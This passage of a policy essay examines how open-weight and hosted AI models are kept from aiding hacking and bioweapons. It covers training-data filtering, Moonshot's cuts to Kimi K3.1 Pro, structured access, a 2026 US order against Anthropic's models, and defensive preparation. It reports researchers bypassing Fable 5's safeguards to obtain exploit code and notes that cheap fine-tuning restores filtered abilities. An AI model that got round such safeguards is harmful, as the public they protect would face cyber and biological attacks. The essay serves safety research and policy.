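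Casper and colleagues suggest that defences might last longer if developers built them in during pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a version of this in *DETER*. They filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in their smallest model to twentyfold in their largest. The amount of fine-tuning needed is still tiny in absolute terms, since one H100 at half its peak speed could process 2.09 million tokens in under half a minute.

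Specialised biology models are a particular concern because many use too little compute to reach any legal threshold. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters and left viral proteins out of the training data. This made the larger models clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while they stayed about as good with other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing data restored almost all of the lost ability and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Developers have already left data out as a safeguard in open-weight releases, including the biology models Evo 2 and ESM3-open.

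It is uncertain how these results carry over to the models people worry about most. Encouragingly, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in the studies by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald and colleagues. But Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training data to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A model that size might work out some of the missing knowledge from permitted text, and Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. They also report that filtering was ineffective in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why a filter worked in one model and failed in another.

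### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a leading developer, tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it in October 2026. The model's ability to exploit software flaws had kept rising during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

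Moonshot then tested its models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model got the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts to build a working attack. The scores come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
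| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained about 57 points on Kimi K3. The cuts prevented 9.5 of those points, or one-sixth. They doubled the number of failures, but that would barely hinder an attacker who could choose between targets. If success on each flaw were independent, an attacker with three flaws to try would have a 99.3% chance of exploiting at least one, compared with 99.9% without the cuts.

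The most likely reason for such a small drop is that hacking depends heavily on programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. The cuts also came late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so it began with whatever K3 had already learned about security. Moonshot may also have missed some relevant material. This one comparison can't separate these explanations or show what filtering from the start of pretraining would achieve.

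The 81% score also doesn't mean that the model could break into most systems. Kimi K3 scored 33% on Moonshot's test but fully exploited none of the 41 Chrome flaws that UK AISI and CAISI gave it, so Moonshot's test is probably much easier than theirs.

Moonshot justifies the release by comparing it with what people can already use. It says that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro still trails closed models released three or more months earlier. Moonshot adds that defenders benefit from open models too, for instance when checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot's principle is clear, and few developers have published one. But it sets no upper limit on hacking ability, because the permitted level rises whenever closed models improve. Moonshot also treats closed models as equally available to criminals, even though their providers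 can block requests and ban users.

Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same comparison, with and without the cuts. The comparison would be more useful if it also included the score after fine-tuning, since an attacker could try to restore the missing skill that way.

### Weaker and narrower releases

A developer could also keep its full model private and publish a reduced version. Doing this with filtering is expensive because each version needs its own training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) proposes a way to get several versions from one run. The method adds small modules to an ordinary network, each assigned to a sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module always learns from the text, while the shared part of the network learns from it only some of the time. Deleting the module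 afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and producing five versions took a fifth of the training compute that five filtered models would have needed. In further tests with up to 5 billion parameters, the method still matched filtering closely. A developer could publish the model without its sensitive modules and offer the complete one to trusted users. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, including cybersecurity papers, rather than whether they could attack a computer. Their simulated attacker also had only about half a million tokens for fine-tuning, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover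 some of the lost ability.

Casper and colleagues discuss other arrangements short of full release. A developer can let a small group use the model first, watch for problems, and improve its safeguards before publishing the weights. It can also publish most of the network and keep a few layers on its own servers. Every token must then travel between the user and the developer, which slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers if they are small. The developer can also encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with its help, but this is currently practical only for networks with tens of millions of parameters. All these arrangements leave users dependent on the developer, so a clinic with an unreliable internet connection would lose much of the benefit of a downloadable model.

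### Testing the worst case first

Testing only the finished model will make it look safer than it is, whichever safeguard the developer chooses. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported trying to undo its safeguards by fine-tuning it before release.

Researchers have not agreed on how large a budget such a test should assume. The choice can decide the result, since a safeguard that survives a hundred steps of fine-tuning may fail after a thousand. A safeguard that resists one way of altering a model, such as fine-tuning, may also fail against another. Without a common standard, developers have an incentive to choose a test they can pass. The *Deep Ignorance* results suggest that a good test should also give the model access to outside documents.

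Small developers should be able to afford a basic version of the test. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $50 in chip time. Testing a model with trillions of parameters costs far more, but so does training one. The results are most useful before release, when the developer can still retrain the model or publish a weaker one. Retraining can be very expensive, though, because a mistake in the filter may not show up until the end of a long training run.

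### What legitimate users lose

The medical experiments give some idea of what filtering takes away. Rathi and Radford's filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and were slightly worse at biology, though not at other sciences. Glarou and Jaggi's extra suppression increased their largest model's error more than filtering alone did. The increase was about three times as large on medical questions and about a third larger on biology questions. A filter for weapons knowledge would be narrower than one for all of medicine, but it could still remove material that people need to develop vaccines or study an outbreak, especially if the developer discarded every document containing suspicious terms.

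Filtering would hurt a laboratory that relied on free models more than a wealthy one, which could pay for a closed model with fuller knowledge. The poorer laboratory could recover some of the loss by giving the model the relevant papers or fine-tuning it on them. An attacker could do the same, so these methods reduce both the harm filtering does to honest scientists and the protection it gives the public.

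The trade-off is harder in cybersecurity, where harmful and useful abilities overlap closely. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It seems to work less well on narrow scientific topics or general behaviour such as rudeness, and its effect is uncertain where abilities overlap in this way. If Moonshot had filtered heavily enough to bring its model back to Kimi K3's 33%, the model would probably have been worse at programming and much less useful to defenders. Hugging Face needed help with defence when it turned to GLM-5.2 during the July break-in.

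One company's restraint also has limited effect while others publish comparable models. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored a few points higher than the released K3.1 Pro, so a criminal could download the DeepSeek model instead. Small developers who build on an existing open-weight model inherit its knowledge, however carefully they choose their own data.

Filtering would do more if every leading open-weight developer removed the same narrow set of biological material. That seems easier to agree on than limits on hacking ability, because few customers need a chatbot that knows how to make a virus more dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues also suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data, because their models learned little about a family of viruses without examples from it. This could keep new data from attackers, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already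 public.

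## Can controlled access share the benefits while defenders prepare?

Controlled access can give defenders a strong model some months before criminals have anything similar, and subsidies can bring that model to people who couldn't otherwise afford it. But whoever controls the service can take it away, as users of Anthropic's best models found in June 2026. The extra months help only if people use them to repair software, screen DNA orders and prepare for emergencies. In biology, some of that work could take years, much longer than open-weight models have recently taken to catch up.

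### How structured access works

Structured access lets people use a model under conditions the provider sets and can withdraw. Shevlane (2022) argues in *Structured Access* that publishing a model with a few pieces missing is a poor alternative. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to generate replies. Users could get no text from it unless they found similar code online, and then they could use the model freely. With a hosted service, people send requests to the model but never receive the model file.

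The provider can then decide who uses the model and for what. It can check identities, offer trusted users a more capable tier, limit how many questions each account may ask, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can also remove an ability that turns out to be dangerous. When OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way, it allowed generally safe uses such as extracting keywords, banned spam, and judged sensitive uses such as writing social media posts case by case. Such rules do little unless the provider also stops people from copying or modifying the model to get round them.

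Anthropic applied the same idea in June 2026, when it released one underlying model in two forms. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. On Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange and block anything that looks like dangerous hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless too, so that someone who gets slightly past them should still be well short of the dangerous abilities.

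A cautious filter also blocks honest users. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million requests about computer security include 1,000 from attackers, and that the filter blocks 99% of those and 2% of the rest. It stops 990 harmful requests and 19,980 innocent ones, so about 95% of what it blocks is harmless. A separate tier for known defenders keeps their legitimate requests from being blocked and lets the provider keep the filter strict for everyone else.

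Identity checks can fail, though. The distillation campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Monitoring also requires the provider to see what customers are doing. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and accepts that this has real drawbacks. A hospital that can't let another company store its patient notes would still need a local model, even if someone else paid for the hosted one.

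Shevlane thinks better services could recover some of the advantages of open weights. A provider could fine-tune the model for a customer after checking the proposed change. A researcher could send a program that examines the model's inner workings, and the provider would run it and return the results. Outsiders could then look for safety problems in a closed model, but only in the ways its owner allowed.

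### Who decides who gets in?

These arrangements give a lot of power to companies that also have products to sell. Shevlane replies that governments can regulate access decisions, much as they stop shops from selling alcohol to children, or an independent body can set the standards. He also doubts that publishing the weights would spread power as widely as people assume. Each user would be free to do as they liked with the model but would have no say in what others did with it. Those who already have power may gain most, since an employee, for example, can't use workplace surveillance software on their boss.

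That reply depends on somebody making the rules. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) describes leading companies' access decisions as often ad hoc, opaque and based on little evidence. The paper recommends that each company test the effects of different kinds of access, define its categories of user, and commit in advance to when it will grant or withdraw access. Written rules would probably help small applicants most, because a university in Accra may not know whom to ask, whereas a large bank can call the provider.

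*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* raises a similar concern that access programmes for researchers could favour well-connected institutions. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend a standard procedure for granting access, and suggest that NAIRR, a US programme that provides AI resources to researchers, might be well placed to set it. Shevlane suggests a central site that would host many developers' models, with experts deciding who could use each one. This would also help university groups that build a risky model but can't afford to host it securely.

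### Paying for access

A fair application process doesn't help people who can't afford the service. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, groups proposals for richer countries and companies to share the gains from AI by what would be shared. Some proposals would share the means of building AI, for instance through a pool of computing power modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, or subsidised cloud computing for developers in poor countries. Others would make finished systems cheaper, through lower prices in poorer regions or government finance for exports. A third group would share money, perhaps through a global fund that owned stock in AI companies and paid out the dividends.

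The sums pledged so far to widen access to AI are small. GovAI's full report, by Claire Dennis and colleagues (2025), mentions an American-backed partnership that pledged $100 million for training and wider access to AI in developing countries. If all of it were spent on renting chips at $2 an hour, it would cover about 5,700 H100s for a year, or 0.03% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI estimates the world has. One training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP would use all of that chip time. At $1 per million tokens, the same money would buy 100 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each. Subsidising use therefore reaches many more people than subsidising training, but leaves them dependent on someone else's model.

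A pledge also doesn't show that people will benefit. Judging by the trials in Kenya and Nigeria, a subsidy that pays only for tokens may achieve much less than one that also pays for teachers and coaching.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative. It would develop or buy AI systems with money from member states and development programmes, then work with local businesses, charities and governments to adapt them to needs that the market neglects. More speculatively, it could give countries a legitimate way to use very powerful models without building their own. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues warn that without new arrangements, AI development could exclude billions of people from its benefits.

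One objection is that the market may spread most of these benefits anyway. Clare and colleagues note that prices are falling fast and that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models. The GovAI report adds that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all available in most countries by January 2025. This weakens the case for subsidising ordinary chatbots. The objection is weaker for people without a computer or a reliable connection, and for restricted models that providers don't sell to everyone.

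Rich countries could attach conditions to their help, such as requiring a country to follow safety standards in return for cheap access to AI. The GovAI report compares this with "Atoms for Peace", the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. But in some models of competition, sharing technology could make matters worse, because a country that had fallen too far behind to compete might decide it now had a chance of winning.

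Defensive tools are easier to share because the country sharing them benefits too. The United States already gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. AI that detects disease outbreaks or repairs widely used software could similarly protect people in both countries.

The GovAI report also warns that leading countries might break their promises. A country that had planned around foreign AI could then be more vulnerable than if nobody had offered it any.

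### The June 2026 order

On the evening of 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to iFeng Tech's *美商务部长警告信曝光* (2026), which draws on a copy obtained by Bloomberg, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before providing either model to a foreign person anywhere in the world, and officials would decide each case separately. Lutnick cited a law on civilian technology that foreign militaries might use for intelligence, but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) also covers the letter.

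The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic later explained that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same things, and argued that the report revealed nothing specific to its new model. If so, the marginal risk was very low. However, most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the problem down. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the administration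 was concerned that hostile users might bypass the safeguards altogether.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Fable 5 was still off at that point. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes some sense, because Anthropic and the government knew who would be using it. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nearly three weeks off. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

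Anthropic made several changes at the same time, perhaps in return. A new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. Government testers will get earlier access to new models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them.

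The case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to share AI through hosted services. A foreign ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 could only wait or switch to a weaker model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find every internal tool that might call a restricted model on behalf of a foreign employee. Better identity checks would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans, but they would also have made it easier to cut off only foreigners.

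Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts. That would protect developers from arbitrary orders. Foreign users would also need, for example, a guaranteed notice period or a fallback model they can run on their own servers.

### Delay is useful only if people use it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025) shares some people's fear of catastrophic misuse but rejects their conclusion that governments must keep dangerous models away from most users indefinitely. The cost of reproducing any given ability falls so fast that the controls would have to cover smaller and smaller groups. Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with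 a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Nuclear controls didn't have that problem, yet they have required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Inspectors at least had a scarce physical material to control.

Toner wants governments to treat the gap between the first model with a dangerous ability and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer", or preparation time. They can lengthen it by delaying open releases a little, or start work sooner by forecasting which abilities are coming. Put as a sum,

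time exposed = time needed to prepare − (advance warning + delay)

Suppose defenders need twelve months to prepare, forecasters give two months' warning, and the ability spreads five months after it first appears. People are exposed for the remaining five months. Preparing five months faster would close that gap just as well as another five months of delay, without keeping the model from anyone with a good use for it.

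What should they do with the time? Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, look for ways to reduce harm without changing which models exist or who has them. They point out that 29 organisations had already trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. As the number grows, governments will find it harder to supervise every developer. Their measures fall into three groups, which they illustrate with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails and steal a company's secrets:

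- Avoidance makes the misuse harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and governments can make punishment more likely.
- Defence makes the attempt fail. Staff can learn to recognise such emails, and only a few of them need access to the most sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage if the attempt succeeds. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief doesn't know which to trust.

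Remedies for an attack on a power grid include backup generators in hospitals and regular practice at restarting the system. These measures work whether the attacker used a closed model, a stolen one or one that is free to download, and the generators are just as useful after a storm.

Climate policy makes the same distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that about 27% of climate finance goes to preparation.

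They don't claim that their examples are the best measures, and Toner, who isn't a specialist in computer security or biology, offers a similar list only as a sketch. Getting organisations to act in time is the harder problem. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to respond to smoking after its dangers were widely understood. A government with five months will probably achieve much more if it has already chosen the agencies, set aside the money and practised for an emergency.

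### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tested this idea in practice. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to a select group so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. Defenders had roughly five months before the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks.

After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it and write a fix, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. AI can greatly speed up the search, but that doesn't make a hospital install updates any sooner. If 10% of the remaining vulnerable machines get a fix each month, 59% are still vulnerable after five months. Extending the delay to ten months would reduce that to 35%, while raising the monthly rate to 30% would reduce it to 17% in five months.

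Early access can go to fairly few people if the aim is to find flaws in shared software, because one good team can find a flaw that affects millions of machines. Far more organisations need help installing the fixes, including hospitals and small governments that will never join Project Glasswing. Toner suggests a large programme to train the companies and agencies that run essential services, and support for security products that build in the newest models' abilities.

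Defenders with early access may still overlook important software. A small group of security teams may check the best-known programs and miss an obscure component that many of those programs depend on.

Defenders also need access before an emergency starts. Hugging Face set up a downloaded model in the middle of an attack in July, but few hospitals could do the same. Providers could approve a hospital's security staff in advance, or an outside firm that protects many hospitals. They would also have to include organisations outside the United States, since those often run the same software.

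### Screening orders for DNA

Some protection can come after a person has had help from an AI model. Many biologists don't make the DNA they work with. They send a sequence to a company, which manufactures the DNA and posts it back. The company can screen orders by checking the customer and the sequence before filling them. Someone who got dangerous advice from a model on a private computer, where no provider could see it, would still have to get past this check to order the DNA.

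The measures Toner recommends for the preparation time include wider screening, modeled on the rules in President Biden's now-revoked executive order on AI. Shevlane also mentions proposals to build locks into the machines that make DNA, because more laboratories can now buy their own.

The share of the DNA market that is screened matters more than the average quality of the checks. Suppose that companies with 80% of the market screen their orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. If dangerous orders were spread evenly across the market, 24% would get through. But a person who is turned away can try another company, so the unscreened 20% of the market is a much bigger problem than the 5% error rate. Governments would need to agree on common rules, and perhaps pay for the checks so that screening doesn't make DNA more expensive for small laboratories.

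Screening DNA orders leaves scientists free to use a capable biology model, whereas filtering the model's training data might not. However, screening can only address harm that depends on ordering DNA, not hacking or fraud.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who gains access | Which misuse it limits | Who decides | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers of access to a closed model | Everyone gets a filtered version, vetted users get more | Misuse of that provider's model | The provider, within the law | False identities, jailbreaks, stolen weights or an equally capable open-weight model |
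| Early access for defenders | Selected security teams | Attacks on the flaws they repair | The provider, sometimes with government approval | Slow repairs or an early rival release |
| Public computing programmes | Researchers and small developers | None, unless the programme checks projects | A public agency | Budgets too small to matter |
| Subsidised use of hosted models | People and institutions in poorer countries | Whatever the provider's safeguards cover | Donors and the provider | The money runs out or a government cuts off access |
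| A Frontier AI Collaborative | Member countries and neglected groups | Misuse of the models it controls | Its members | Leading countries refuse to share or later withdraw |
| Export licences for a hosted model | Citizens and licensed foreigners | Foreign misuse of that model | One government | Similar models from other suppliers |
| Screening of DNA orders | No change in access to AI | Attacks that depend on ordered DNA | Governments and DNA suppliers | Suppliers that don't screen |

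Several of these proposals work better together. Subsidised access to a well-guarded model could bring the benefits to poorer countries, while early repairs and DNA screening reduce the harm from models that nobody controls. But only a public computing programme, or a Collaborative willing to hand over the weights, would give users something they could keep if the provider withdrew.

### When attackers keep the advantage

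Heim and Pilz warn in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that some fields, such as biotechnology, may greatly favour the attacker even if the defender has a stronger model. If a vaccine takes two years to test, manufacture and deliver, and the dangerous ability spreads in six months, even defenders who use the delay perfectly will be without the vaccine for eighteen months.

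Attackers can also benefit from having many targets. If 1,000 hospitals each have a 99% chance of withstanding an attack, about ten will probably still fail, and a ransomware gang needs only one of them to pay. Some equipment is also too old to repair and too expensive to replace. Once someone has made and shared a fake sexual image, there may be no useful defence, which leaves only deterrence, removal and help for the victim.

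Preparation can also fail because the warning was wrong. Toner's example is a new technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. Several threats could also arrive at once during an economic or political crisis, and Toner is not optimistic about that case. Toner also doesn't expect this strategy to work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have far less experience with them than with criminals who get better tools.

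For abilities that strongly favour the attacker, Heim and Pilz want governments to act early and try to delay the spread substantially, if necessary by controlling computing power more tightly. That could justify much stricter rules for a model that helps make pandemic viruses than for one that finds software flaws. Stricter rules would still only delay the spread, and the delay would get shorter as training such a model takes less computing power.

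Defenders can shorten the gap by starting before anyone knows which virus to expect. Toner's suggestions include antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, spare capacity for making vaccines, stocks of protective equipment, and better systems for detecting outbreaks. In 2025, Toner judged that the warning was already clear for models that help novices make known pathogens, so defenders have had more than a year to prepare for that danger.
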